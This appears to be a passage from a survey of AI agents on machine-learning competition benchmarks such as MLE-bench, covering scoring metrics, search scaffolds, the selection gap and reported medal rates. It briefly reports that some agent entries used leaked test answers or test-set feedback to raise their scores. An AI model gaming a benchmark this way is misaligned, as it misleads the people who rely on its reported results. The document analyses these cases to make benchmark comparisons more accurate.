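*FML-bench* uses a simpler measure of the same kind, the share of comparisons with other agents that an agent wins, with ties not counted as wins. Such measures don't depend on the scale of the metric, but they do depend on which agents take part, so adding a weak agent raises everyone else's win rate. And because the agents are compared only with one another, the results don't show how they compare with people.

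### One set of runs, different winners

Ko and colleagues' results are an unusually clear example of conflicting measures. They trained a model to predict a program's output without running it, and used the predictions to guide the AIDE scaffold in several ways. One version, Fusion, combines several candidate programs into a new one, and another, Pairwise, compares candidates two at a time. Each version made three attempts at each of 17 contests from MLE-bench Lite, 51 in total, with eight hours per attempt.

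| Result of 51 attempts | Plain AIDE | Fusion | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medals | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Medals of any kind | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| No valid submission | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean percentile, with invalid attempts as 0 | 36.9 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Mean percentile of valid submissions only | 47.0 | 49.1 | 46.4 |

Plain AIDE won twice as many golds as Fusion and the same number of medals, but Fusion's mean percentile was 10 points higher. Depending on the metric, a developer could truthfully report that Fusion made the agent worse, made no difference, or made it much better. Pairwise won more golds and more medals than Fusion but had a lower mean percentile.

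Most of Fusion's lead over plain AIDE came from producing valid submissions more often. Eleven of plain AIDE's attempts produced no valid submission, and each counts as 0 in the mean. Among valid submissions, Fusion led by only about 2 points, though the two averages cover somewhat different contests. A mean percentile therefore combines how often an agent produces a valid submission with how well those submissions score, and readers need the valid submission rate to separate the two.

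The six versions of the agent won 31 gold medals, 17 of them in one contest on detecting insults in online comments. That contest had only 50 teams, so the top five places earned gold, and all but one of the versions' 18 submissions reached that level. Twelve of the 17 contests produced no gold, and nine produced no medal at all. Percentiles still distinguished the versions on those nine. In one of them, on identifying birds from recordings, the versions' average percentiles ranged from 0 to 36.6.

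Luck also matters with so few attempts, since one more gold raises a version's gold rate by 2 percentage points. Ko and colleagues base their conclusions on mean percentile and give medal rates only for comparison with other work. Mean percentile seems the better choice for comparing agents of middling ability. Medals are more useful for finding out whether an agent can match the leading human teams, which an average percentile can easily obscure.

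### Who is on the leaderboard

Every measure based on medals or ranks depends on who entered. Leaderboards rank teams, most of which have one member. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026), a study of Kaggle's public archive, counted 444,698 individual participations in 214 medal-eligible contests between 2018 and 2025. In 73% of these participations, the person competed alone. The 197,561 people involved entered an average of only about 2.25 of these contests each over the eight years.

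The pool of possible entrants has also changed. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports that Kaggle reached one million registrations in June 2017 and had 13.3 million members by May 2023. Many members joined to learn. For example, a five-day course on generative AI coincided with more than 30,000 registrations on a single day in March 2025. Beating half the entrants in a 2013 contest therefore means beating a different mix of people than in a 2023 contest.

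Some entries involve very little original work, because an entrant can submit the output of somebody else's public notebook with few or no changes. Bönisch and Losaria describe an archive of about 5.9 million public notebooks. Beginners who copy one can finish well above their own ability, which makes the leaderboard harder to climb. Copying also means that many entries may represent the same solution, so an agent that improves slightly on a popular notebook can pass many teams at once.

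Tan and colleagues describe the leaderboard population as a mix of serious competitors, casual entrants and teams whose solutions came from automated tools. They warn against comparing percentages across papers that count different sets of teams. Yao notes that Kaggle doesn't prohibit AI assistance. The "human" results in contests from 2023 onwards include work by people who used language models.

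Yao's data can be used to estimate roughly how beating 90% of a leaderboard differs from beating 90% of expert competitors. Kaggle gives members the lifetime titles of Expert, Master and Grandmaster for accumulating medals. For each contest from 2023 to 2025, Yao selected the tenth of entrants with the highest titles, most of them Masters and Grandmasters. Only 31.8% of this group finished in the top tenth of the leaderboard, compared with 13.9% of entrants picked at random. The random figure is probably above 10% because Yao credits a team's result to every member and larger teams tend to do better. An entry at the 90th percentile of teams would therefore have beaten about 86% of all participants, but only about 68% of the highest-titled group.

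Even titled Kaggle members are an imperfect stand-in for experts. On average they beat 69% of the field, but that figure includes contests they may have entered casually and abandoned after a few submissions. It fairly reflects what they achieve in practice and probably understates what they can do when they try hard.

Competitions differ in how strong their entrants are, and one way to allow for this is to rate the entrants. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024), which presents an agent called Agent K, calculates an Elo-type rating for every Kaggle participant from private leaderboard ranks in medal-awarding contests, with everyone starting at 1,500. For each contest used to test the agent, it then averages the ratings of the people who reached bronze level. A medal won against highly rated people is stronger evidence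 of skill than one from a contest with weaker medallists, but Kaggle's medal table does not reflect this difference.

### The comparison with nine top competitors

Chan and colleagues compare a perfect medal rate on MLE-bench, meaning a medal in all 75 competitions, with what the best Kaggle competitors have achieved over years. In October 2024 they found only nine people who had won medals in more than 75 different contests. This conveys that a perfect rate would be extraordinary, but it compares a rate with a lifetime total.

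A person's medal total depends heavily on time. Someone who entered ten contests a year and won a medal in every one would need seven and a half years to collect 75, whereas a developer can run an agent on all 75 contests in parallel and finish in a day. Few people have that much spare time, however skilled they are. A person's total also includes medals won as part of a team. Old medals are a poor guide to present ability because, as Yao found, medals lose nearly all their power to predict later results after the first year.

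In other respects the comparison puts the agent at a disadvantage. People can choose contests with the kinds of data they know, while the agent has to attempt every contest in the benchmark. A person's lifetime medal total also leaves out how many contests they entered without winning a medal. In Yao's data, even the tenth of entrants with the most medals reached the top tenth less than a third of the time, so probably no person could come close to a 100% medal rate on a fixed list of contests. In large contests, where bronze requires a top-tenth finish, an agent with a medal rate of about a third would match that group.

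One of the nine is Luca Massaron, co-author of *The Kaggle Book*, whose web page *Kaggle Achievements* lists 5 gold, 38 silver and 46 bronze medals, so about 6% are gold. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged about seven golds per run of MLE-bench, more than half of all its medals. Chan and colleagues note that becoming a Grandmaster requires five golds, but they caution that the agent did not compete under the original conditions. The unusually high proportion of golds is another reason for caution, because it would be expected if many of them came from contests like those on cacti and insults, where a score good enough for bronze is at or near the cutoff for gold.

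## How agents search for a winning solution

Most competition agents repeat the same loop. The backbone model writes a complete program that loads the data, trains a predictive model and produces a submission file. The scaffold runs the program and records its validation score, which is its score on examples held out from the training data. The backbone model then tries to fix the program if it crashed or improve it if it worked. When time runs out, the agent usually submits the program with the best validation score. Agents differ mainly in how they choose which program to work on next, what they show the backbone model when it edits, and how they evaluate programs.

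### AIDE's tree search

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine learning engineering as a search for the highest-scoring program. Their agent, which Ko and colleagues describe as the base of most later ones, stores everything it tries in a tree, with each new program attached to the one it came from. A fixed rule, not the language model, picks one of three operations at each step:

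- **Draft:** the model writes a short plan and a new program from scratch.
- **Debug:** the model reads the error message of a crashed program and repairs the code without changing the approach.
- **Improve:** the model makes exactly one change to a working program, such as switching the training algorithm, so that any difference in the score has a clear cause.

In simplified form, the whole search is:

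```
until the time or step limit:
    if there are fewer than D drafts:
        new = draft(task, summary of earlier attempts)
    else if a crashed program has debugging attempts left:
        new = debug(crashed program, error message)
    else:
        new = improve(best working program, summary of earlier attempts)
    run new, read its validation score, add it to the tree
submit the program with the best validation score
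```

Suppose AIDE begins with two drafts in a contest like the one on cacti. With invented scores, the first five steps might look like this:

| Step | Operation | Resulting program | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | A: a small neural network trained from scratch | 0.91 |
| 2 | Draft | B: a larger network already trained on other photos | Crashed |
| 3 | Debug B | C: B with the image size corrected | 0.95 |
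| 4 | Improve C | D: C with rotated copies of the training photos added | 0.97 |
| 5 | Improve D | E: D with a different training algorithm | 0.96 |

At step 6, AIDE goes back to D and tries a different change, because E scored lower. If time ran out here, it would submit D. AIDE's search is what computer scientists call greedy, meaning that it only improves the best program it has, so it will never return to A, even if two or three changes would have made A better than D.

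The full history of a run would soon fill the prompt, so AIDE gives the model a summary of earlier ideas and their scores. It also keeps the prompt short by including only basic facts about the data, such as the number of rows and the column names, but this means the model has to write code with little information about the data.

Ko and colleagues explain that each candidate program computes and prints its own validation score, using data it held back, and a language model reads the output to extract the score and check for errors. Two programs may therefore compute their scores on different examples, and a mistake in the scoring code can make a bad program look excellent. Each candidate also requires a full training run, so an agent may test only a few in contests that need long training.

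### Search policies and editing operators

AIDE's results depend on its rule for choosing programs and on its instructions for changing them. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two so that each can be changed while the other stays fixed. In its framework, AIRA-dojo, a search policy selects the program to work on, and operators such as draft, debug and improve turn it into a new one. AIDE is one of many possible combinations, a greedy policy with a particular set of operators.

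Toledo and colleagues also wrote their own operators. The prompts call for simple ideas at first and more elaborate ones after the search has made several attempts from the same program. When the model drafts or improves a program, the prompt includes only other attempts that started from the same place, which encourages it to try something different. When the model debugs, the prompt includes the whole chain of earlier repairs, so it is less likely to undo a fix and then redo it. The prompts also instruct the model to reason at length before answering.

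They paired these operators with a greedy policy, an evolutionary one, and Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Monte Carlo tree search spends some of its time on branches that don't currently look best. It starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

average score + c × √(ln(parent's visits) / child's visits)

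until it reaches a program with no children. The first term favours branches that have done well. The second favours branches the search has rarely visited, and the constant c sets how much that matters. Toledo and colleagues rescale the validation scores using the lowest and highest seen so far, and they normally set c to 0.25.

For example, suppose a program has 20 visits and two children. Child X has an average score of 0.80 over 15 visits, and child Y has 0.72 over 4 visits:

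X: 0.80 + 0.25 × √(ln 20 / 15) = 0.91

Y: 0.72 + 0.25 × √(ln 20 / 4) = 0.94

The search picks Y, although X has the better average. If two more visits leave Y's average at 0.72, Y's value falls to 0.90 and the search returns to X. If c were 0, the search would compare only the averages and stay with X until X's average fell below Y's.

When the agent reaches the end of a branch, it writes five new programs based on the one there and runs them. It then uses their validation scores to update the average for every program above them in the tree. In a board game, the equivalent step is often a quick simulation of the rest of the game. A training run has no such shortcut, so exploration takes much more computing time here than in chess or Go.

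*ML-Master* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula but replaces the validation score with a reward for certain events. A crash earns −1. A working program earns one point each for beating the best score so far, fixing a fault in its parent, and completing a round of improvement. These rewards don't depend on the metric's scale, but a tiny improvement on the best score earns as much as a huge one.

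ML-Master also abandons unproductive programs. It allows three failed attempts to improve a program by at least 0.1% and limits how many repairs it makes in a row. It explores three branches at once. When the model edits a program, it receives notes on that program's parent and on programs at the same depth in other branches, so it can build on its own branch without repeating work from the others.

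More exploration doesn't always help. Toledo and colleagues found that changing the search policy made little difference when they kept AIDE's operators, which suggests that the model's edits were limiting progress. *FML-bench* suggests that greedy search tends to work better when many different changes would improve a program, while tree and evolutionary searches do better when improvements are rare. An agent can't tell in advance which situation it is in, but it can start with greedy search and broaden the search when progress stops.

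### Populations and parallel workers

Evolutionary agents keep a population of programs and create new ones from its better members. In Toledo and colleagues' version, the population has a fixed size, and a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. The model either improves one parent or combines useful parts of two, which is called crossover. The new programs then replace the weakest. FM-Agent, also evolutionary, runs several populations in parallel, called "islands".

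*MLEvolve* presents an agent that searches a tree of programs but can share ideas between branches. If several attempts in a branch bring no improvement, the model reviews what has recently worked and failed there. Later in the run, it may also look at the best programs from other branches. If the whole search stalls, the model combines ideas from several branches into a new starting program.

MLEvolve also narrows its search over time. At first it uses an upper-confidence formula like the one above, with a reward of −1 for a failure, 1 for a program that works, and 2 for one that sets a new best score in its branch. Later, it increasingly picks from a list of the best programs in the whole tree, with probability proportional to 1/rank. On a list of three, the best program has a 55% chance, the next 27% and the last 18%. In the developers' measurements, the effective number of branches being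 searched fell from 4.8 early in the search to 2.8 late in it, but stayed near 4.3 with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search.

All these methods need many attempts, which are hard to get from a single GPU. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that in demanding contests, an agent that waits for each run to finish can test only about 1 to 20 programs a day. Their agent, AIRA_2, has eight workers, each with its own GPU. As soon as a worker finishes, it gets a new parent program to change, so a slow training run holds up only one worker.

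AIRA_2 chooses parents by rank, so it doesn't have to compare scores on different scales. In a population of N programs, the one with rank r has a weight of

(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

where a lower "temperature" T favours the top ranks more strongly. The developers set T to 0.2, which raises the term in brackets to the fifth power. In a population of ten, the best program then has a 45% chance of selection and the second-best 27%, while the worst has less than one chance in 200,000. For 15% of new programs, AIRA_2 combines two parents.

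In AIDE, the model writes each new program in a single reply without running anything. AIRA_2's workers are themselves agents, so they can inspect the data, run small experiments and fix errors before returning a program. This makes each attempt more productive, but also longer and harder to predict.

One run shows how a search can benefit from a program that looks like a failure. In the contest on magnetic interactions in molecules, AIRA_2 had a good program that trained a separate neural network for each type of interaction. A worker changed it to predict the atoms' electric charges as well, since the extra task might improve the main predictions, but the score fell. AIDE would have gone back to the better program. AIRA_2 selected the worse one as a parent, and the next worker found in that program's logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the model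 was still improving. A larger model with more training time reached bronze level. Combining it with the data preparation from a much weaker program raised the result to silver, and eventually to gold. Hambardzumyan and colleagues picked this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

### Web search, specialised roles and memory

Other designs give the model more information or divide its work among several roles. MLE-STAR, one of the agents that *ScienceFlow* (2026) surveys, begins with a web search for suitable models instead of relying on the backbone model's built-in knowledge. It then tests how much each part of its program contributes to the score and focuses on improving the parts that contribute most, whereas AIDE leaves the choice of what to improve to the model. MLE-STAR also checks its code for ways that information from the test data could influence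 training.

An agent with web access can find methods published after its backbone model was trained. In an archived contest, it might also find the winning solution, so it needs some way to exclude other people's solutions.

R&D-Agent uses a researcher to work on ideas and a developer to work on the code. It runs several series of attempts and merges their results. MLEvolve similarly has a planner that decides what to change and why, and a coder that carries out the plan. The coder can write a whole program, build one module at a time, or edit a few lines. Small edits are useful late in a run, when rewriting a good program from scratch could easily break parts that work.

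MLEvolve also keeps a record of its attempts. When the model plans a change, the scaffold shows it similar earlier ideas and their results. When a program crashes, the scaffold searches for similar errors that the agent has already solved. For the first draft, the agent can consult a list of suitable models for each type of task, which the developers compiled from public code and competition platforms.

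ML-Master 2.0 has a layered memory that condenses experience from one task into lessons it can use on others. People also get better at Kaggle this way. On archived contests, however, reusing lessons risks the kind of overlap between related contests that Jin and colleagues took care to exclude.

*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes PRAXIST, a system that combines separate roles with a memory of past attempts. In each generation, a group of workers runs in parallel. Each worker's assignment specifies the idea to test, the part of the program to change, and the evidence that would count for or against the idea. The system records what each attempt showed, including failures, and how thoroughly the worker tested the idea. Three reviewers then read the results and write memos. One assembles the strongest approach, another looks for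 weak evidence, and the third keeps the effort spread across different approaches. A chair uses the memos to decide which directions the next generation should continue, stop, check or explore.

These records could keep an agent from repeating mistakes or building on a fluke. But they take many model calls to produce, and a backbone model that can keep its own notes may not need them.

### The selection gap

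An agent that has tried hundreds of programs must use only their validation scores to choose which one to submit. As with Kaggle's public leaderboard, the more programs it compares, the more likely the top score is partly luck. The selection gap is the difference in test performance between the program an agent submits and the best one it produced.

Suppose an agent has written one program with a true accuracy of 0.910 and many others with a true accuracy of 0.900. Random error in the validation scores has a standard deviation of 0.005, roughly what one would expect from 3,600 examples, and is independent for each program. The agent picks the program with the highest validation score:

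| Ordinary programs | Average of the highest score among them | Chance of choosing the better program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.906 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.911 | 41% |
| 200 | 0.914 | 25% |

Among 200 programs with a true accuracy of 0.900, the luckiest typically scores 0.914. A slightly better program therefore also needs a lucky score to be chosen. More attempts can still help because they may produce more good programs, but some of that benefit is lost when the agent chooses a lucky program over a better one.

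Toledo and colleagues measured this loss on MLE-bench Lite by letting each agent search as usual and then choosing its final submission by test score. Medal rates rose by 9 to 11.6 percentage points. Using test scores throughout the search gave the Monte Carlo and evolutionary agents no further benefit, so their entire loss came from the final choice. For the greedy agents, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the loss. Noise seems to reduce performance more when the agent always builds on whichever program currently looks best.

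The program that did best on the test was often near the top of the agent's own ranking by validation score. When Toledo and colleagues counted the best test result among the three programs with the highest validation scores, performance rose by about 10%. Human entrants have some of this advantage because they can usually nominate two submissions, while an MLE-bench agent submits only one.

Published results don't always include the selection gap. For each contest, Li and colleagues report PRAXIST's highest score from the official grader, after excluding attempts they considered contaminated. This score measures the best program the system produced, which may be better than the one it would have chosen without seeing the test scores. How the final submission was selected therefore matters when comparing such a result with those of agents that had to choose for themselves.

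### Measuring every program the same way

Toledo and colleagues also found that validation scores could keep rising while test results stopped improving or got worse. When they extended runs to 90 hours, their greedy agent won more medals than it had in 24 hours, but its medal rate eventually fell. They attributed the decline to overfitting to the validation data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, later proposed a different explanation. When each program chooses its own validation split and reports its own score, some programs get an easy split and others contain errors in the scoring code. In some runs, a bug produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data. No correctly scored program could beat it, so the search made no further progress.

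AIRA_2 avoids this by having a separate process score the agent's programs. Before the run, the developers divide the labelled data into three fixed parts. Workers train on 80%, another 10% provides the scores that guide the search, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final submission. The workers never see the labels in either of the smaller parts. Every program is scored on the same examples, so an unusually easy or hard set affects them all, and part of the luck cancels out when the agent compares them.

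With this arrangement, test performance kept improving over 72 hours, even when the team chose the final program using the same 10% that had guided the search. If the search had been overfitting to those examples, that choice should have made test results steadily worse. The continued improvement is good evidence that inconsistent measurement caused most of the earlier decline, at least in runs of this length. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that real overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

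A selection gap of about 4 percentile points remained after 24 hours, because the fixed parts are still finite samples. The method also leaves only 80% of the labelled examples for training, and AIRA_2 doesn't retrain its final model on the rest, although a careful human entrant often would. Someone also has to prepare the fixed splits for each contest, although an agent could probably do this.

### One long coding session

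Much of this machinery dates from when language models could only reply with text. Recent models can work in a coding environment, where they read and write files, run commands and respond to errors on their own.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, built a deliberately plain agent called Malena, with no search tree, population or specialised roles. The backbone model works in a single session for the whole time budget, and if it stops early, a short message prompts it to continue. Besides files and a command line, it has tools for registering a submission, checking the remaining time and hardware use, and running several jobs in the background. The model decides when to explore, what to record, and which ideas to abandon.

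Malena's average selection gap was 1.9 percentile points. The gap was 6.8 points when the same backbone model made a series of attempts, each starting with no knowledge of the others. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that a single session tends to reuse the same validation code, which makes its scores easier to compare. In a separate test on 14 contests, they ran three Malena sessions side by side on one machine. The extra sessions produced better programs, but the agent often failed to pick them. The average percentile of the best submission rose from 69.3 to 71.8, while that of the chosen submission rose from 66.5 to 67.8.

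In a single session, the conversation may outgrow the model's context window, and nothing forces the model to return to an idea it dropped too early. Million-token context windows have eased the first problem. On the second, Brilliantov and colleagues linked shorter coding sessions with different search rules, including greedy and upper-confidence selection, and found no significant differences between the rules. None of the four elaborate scaffolds they tested did better than Malena when run with the strongest backbone models and equal time and hardware.

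## Medal rates reported on MLE-bench since 2024

In October 2024, the best agent that Chan and colleagues tested won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts at the 75 MLE-bench contests. By November 2026, developers were reporting medal rates of 70% to 80%. The rise has no single cause, because developers had switched to stronger backbone models, written new scaffolds and often used faster hardware.

### The first results

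Chan and colleagues ran four models in AIDE and also tried GPT-4o in two general-purpose scaffolds. Their results, as percentages of all attempts, were:

| Model and scaffold | Valid submission | Above median | Gold | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 82.8 | 29.4 | 9.4 | 16.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 54.9 | 14.4 | 5.0 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 51.1 | 12.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 ± 1.8 |
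| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 27.3 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 52.0 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 ± 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |

The figure after ± is the standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically change if the team repeated all its runs. The team ran GPT-4o in AIDE 36 times, o1-preview 16 times, and each other combination 3 times. GPT-4o's lead of about one point over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is well within the error, but o1-preview's lead over both is not.

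Much of o1-preview's advantage came from making valid submissions 1.5 times as often as GPT-4o when both ran in AIDE. About 20% of o1-preview's valid submissions won medals, compared with about 16% of GPT-4o's, a much smaller difference than in their overall medal rates. The agents didn't always use the format checker, even though their prompts encouraged them to. Some ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and ended the run early.

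Results also varied a lot between attempts at the same contest. Given eight attempts at each, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of contests. GPT-4o needed six attempts per contest to reach 17.0%, about what o1-preview achieved with one.

### From 17% to more than 70%

OpenAI keeps a public leaderboard for the benchmark. Outside developers run their agents on their own machines and submit the results. OpenAI paused submissions in April 2026, so the later figures here come from developers' papers. One of the newest, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), reports that its system won medals in 70.7% of the contests in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours.

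These are selected results, with medal rates in percent. An asterisk marks entries whose developers acknowledged using leaked information about the test answers.

| Date | Agent | Backbone model | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 ± 0.8 |
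| Jun 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48.5 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 29.3 ± 0.8 |
| Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 ± 0.4 |
| Nov 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5 Codex | 24 | 65.2 | 45.6 | 31.1 | 48.4 ± 3.6 |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 24 | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 ± 2.5 |
| Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 80.3 | 58.8 | 40.0 | 61.3 ± 0.8 |
| Feb 2026 | Disarray* | Four models from three companies | 24 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 77.8 ± 0.4 |
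| Feb 2026 | LoongFlow* | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 ± 0.8 |
| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 ± 1.3 |
| Mar 2026 | AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 46.7 | 63.1 ± 0.4 |
| Aug 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 ± 1.2 |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24–36 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 53.3 | 73.3 (one run) |
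| Aug 2026 | PRAXIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24–36 | 90.9 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 80.0 (one run) |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | – | – | – | 70.7 (one run) |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | – | – | – | 76.0 (one run) |

The leaderboard lists o1-preview at 17.1%, slightly higher than the figure in the original paper. The best rates stayed near 30% through mid-2025, then rose from 35% in September to Famou-Agent 2.0's 59.6% at the end of December.

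Chen and colleagues describe 76.0% as the highest medal rate anyone has reported on the full benchmark. Their comparison leaves out submissions that used feedback from the test set. It also leaves out Disarray and PRAXIST, which both have higher figures.

### What changed between entries

Some pairs of entries have enough in common to give a rough idea of how much each factor matters:

| The same in both | What changed | Medal rate |
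|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 24 hours | AIDE to R&D-Agent | 17.1% to 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 hours | Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | 43.6% to 59.6% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview to GPT-5 | 22.4% to 35.1% |
| MLEvolve, 12 hours | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% to 65.3% |
| PiEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours to 24 hours | 52.0% to 61.3% |
| MARS, Gemini 3 Pro, 24 hours | One A100 GPU to two H100s | 56.0% to 62.7% |

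The gains range from 4 to 16 points, so none of these changes alone could account for the whole rise. The pairs are also not controlled experiments. A developer may revise a scaffold between entries without renaming it, and a critic has alleged that Famou-Agent's search used test scores. R&D-Agent had half as much time with GPT-5 as with o1-preview, so its improvement may understate the effect of the better model. MARS+, the stronger version of MARS, also had four times as many processor cores.

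Even among entries with Gemini 3 Pro as the main model, medal rates ranged from 50.7% to 64.4%. Some of that spread comes from hardware. The systems in Chen and colleagues' comparison ran on anything from a single V100, an older GPU, to two H100s. The ScienceFlow system could use two GPUs. *ScienceFlow* estimates from records of GPU use that limiting the system to one would have cut its medal rate from 70.2% to 63.6%. That would put it about level with the best entries from March.

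The agents also differ in how they access outside knowledge. Leeroo's agent searches a prepared collection of documents, code and lessons from earlier experiments, while AIBuildAI-2 updates its knowledge base over time. Pro² Agent looks for the problems most likely to limit its score, such as slow data loading, then searches the web and research papers for remedies. It records its confidence in each remedy and tests the remedies one at a time.

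Recent systems have scored highly without using the most expensive models. ScienceFlow ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Pro² Agent wrote its code with Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and matched the 70.7% that AIBuildAI-2 achieved with Claude Opus 4.7. No system in Chen and colleagues' MLE-bench comparison used Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, although both models beat Pro² Agent on a separate test of training language models. Published medal rates may therefore be lower than the strongest models could achieve.

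### Complexity levels and medal colours

Most of the rise in medal rates came from Medium contests. ScienceFlow's overall rate is 53 percentage points higher than o1-preview's in AIDE, with 33 of those points from Medium contests, 13 from Low and 7 from High. This is partly because Medium contests make up half the benchmark, but agents also improved more on them than on the others. In September 2025, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 won medals in 68% of its attempts at Low contests but only 21% at Medium ones. MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 65.3% overall. ScienceFlow's lead over it comes entirely from Medium contests, since the two tied on Low contests and MLEvolve did slightly better on High ones.

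Progress on Low contests seems to have stalled. Six of the results that *ScienceFlow* compares, including its own, are almost exactly 80.3%, which is 53 medals in 66 attempts. A few contests may be responsible. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) used earlier leaderboard results to calculate how often agents won medals in particular Low contests. The rate was 57.0% for detecting cancer in tissue images, 26.2% for the cactus contest, and 0.4% both for identifying dog breeds and for a practice contest from May 2022. Human scores in that practice contest are so close together that a very good model can easily miss the bronze cutoff.

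Agents also differ in the medals they win. These figures are percentages of all attempts, except for the last column:

| Agent and model | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Gold as a share of medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3.4 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 56% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 47% |
| ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 11.1 | 25.8 | 19.6 | 35% |
| MARS+, Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4 | 16.4 | 33.8 | 54% |
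| Pro² Agent, 48 hours | 29.3 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 33% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 21.3 | 45.3 | 62% |
| PRAXIST, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.3 | 13.3 | 65.3 | 82% |

Pro² Agent's medal rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of MARS+, but it won fewer golds. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method mainly turns failures into bronze and silver medals. A developer who wanted an agent to match the leading human teams would probably prefer MARS+.

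### Differences smaller than the noise

ScienceFlow's three runs won 54, 53 and 51 medals. The standard deviation of those counts is 1.53 medals, and dividing it by √3 gives a standard error of 0.88 medals, or 1.2 percentage points. To compare two entries with standard errors a and b, one can divide the gap between them by

√(a² + b²)

A gap less than about twice the combined error could easily be chance, and having only three runs per entry justifies a higher threshold. ScienceFlow leads MLEvolve's 65.3% by 4.9 points, which is 3.4 times the combined error, so the difference is probably real. MLEvolve at 65.3%, Iris at 64.9% and Famou-Agent 2.0 at 64.4% are too close to rank. Thesis at 48.4% and Leeroo at 50.7% are also too close to rank, because Thesis's runs varied so much.

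A single run gives no direct estimate of its own error. One medal adds 1.3 percentage points, so the gap between ScienceFlow's 70.2% and Pro² Agent's 70.7% is less than one medal. Pro² Agent won four more medals with an extra 24 hours. If its runs vary as much as ScienceFlow's, two runs would typically differ by about two medals by chance alone, so the extra time probably helped.

The margins on the leaderboard haven't always meant the same thing. In November 2025, the leaderboard in the repository of Chan and colleagues gave an agent from Operand 39.56% ± 3.26. A later version gives the same rate with a margin of 0.44. The older margin matches the formula

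√(p × (1 − p) / 225)

where p is the medal rate and 225 is the number of attempts in three runs. This formula treats every attempt as an independent draw with the same chance of a medal. The newer margin reflects only the differences between the three totals, and it is much smaller because the total hardly changed from run to run.

The usual standard error shows how much the result might change if the developer ran the agent on the same 75 contests again. Its results on 75 new contests could differ by much more. Treating the contests as a random sample from a larger pool gives an agent with a 70% medal rate a standard error of about 5 points, even if it wins the same medals in every run.

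### Results that developers submit themselves

OpenAI lets developers depart from its standard hardware and time limit but asks them to report any changes. Developers also decide which version of an agent to submit and when. Because the contests are public, developers can revise a scaffold after seeing how it does on the benchmark. A developer who tries many versions and submits the best will tend to report a medal rate that is partly due to luck, even if each run follows the rules.

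The leaderboard is still good evidence of broad progress. Entries face the same contests and medal cutoffs, and the rise from 17% to 61% is far too large to be noise. Many separate teams contributed to the rise, and others can recalculate the totals from their grading reports. But these reports don't show what information an agent used to get its scores. As of February 2026, 12 of the 20 entries added to the leaderboard since the original paper had no public source code, so outsiders could not check what information those agents used.

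### PRAXIST against Claude Code

Li and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running both agents themselves. They compared PRAXIST, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, using Claude Opus 4.8. Both agents used the same pool of H100 GPUs and could run up to eight experiments at once on each contest. The time limit was 24 hours for 70 contests and 36 hours for the other five. PRAXIST won 60 medals and Claude Code won 55.

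That lead is weaker than it looks, partly because each system made only one pass through the benchmark. PRAXIST's figures also use its best accepted official score in each contest, so they leave out the selection gap. Using the best scores may also help explain why 82% of its medals were gold.

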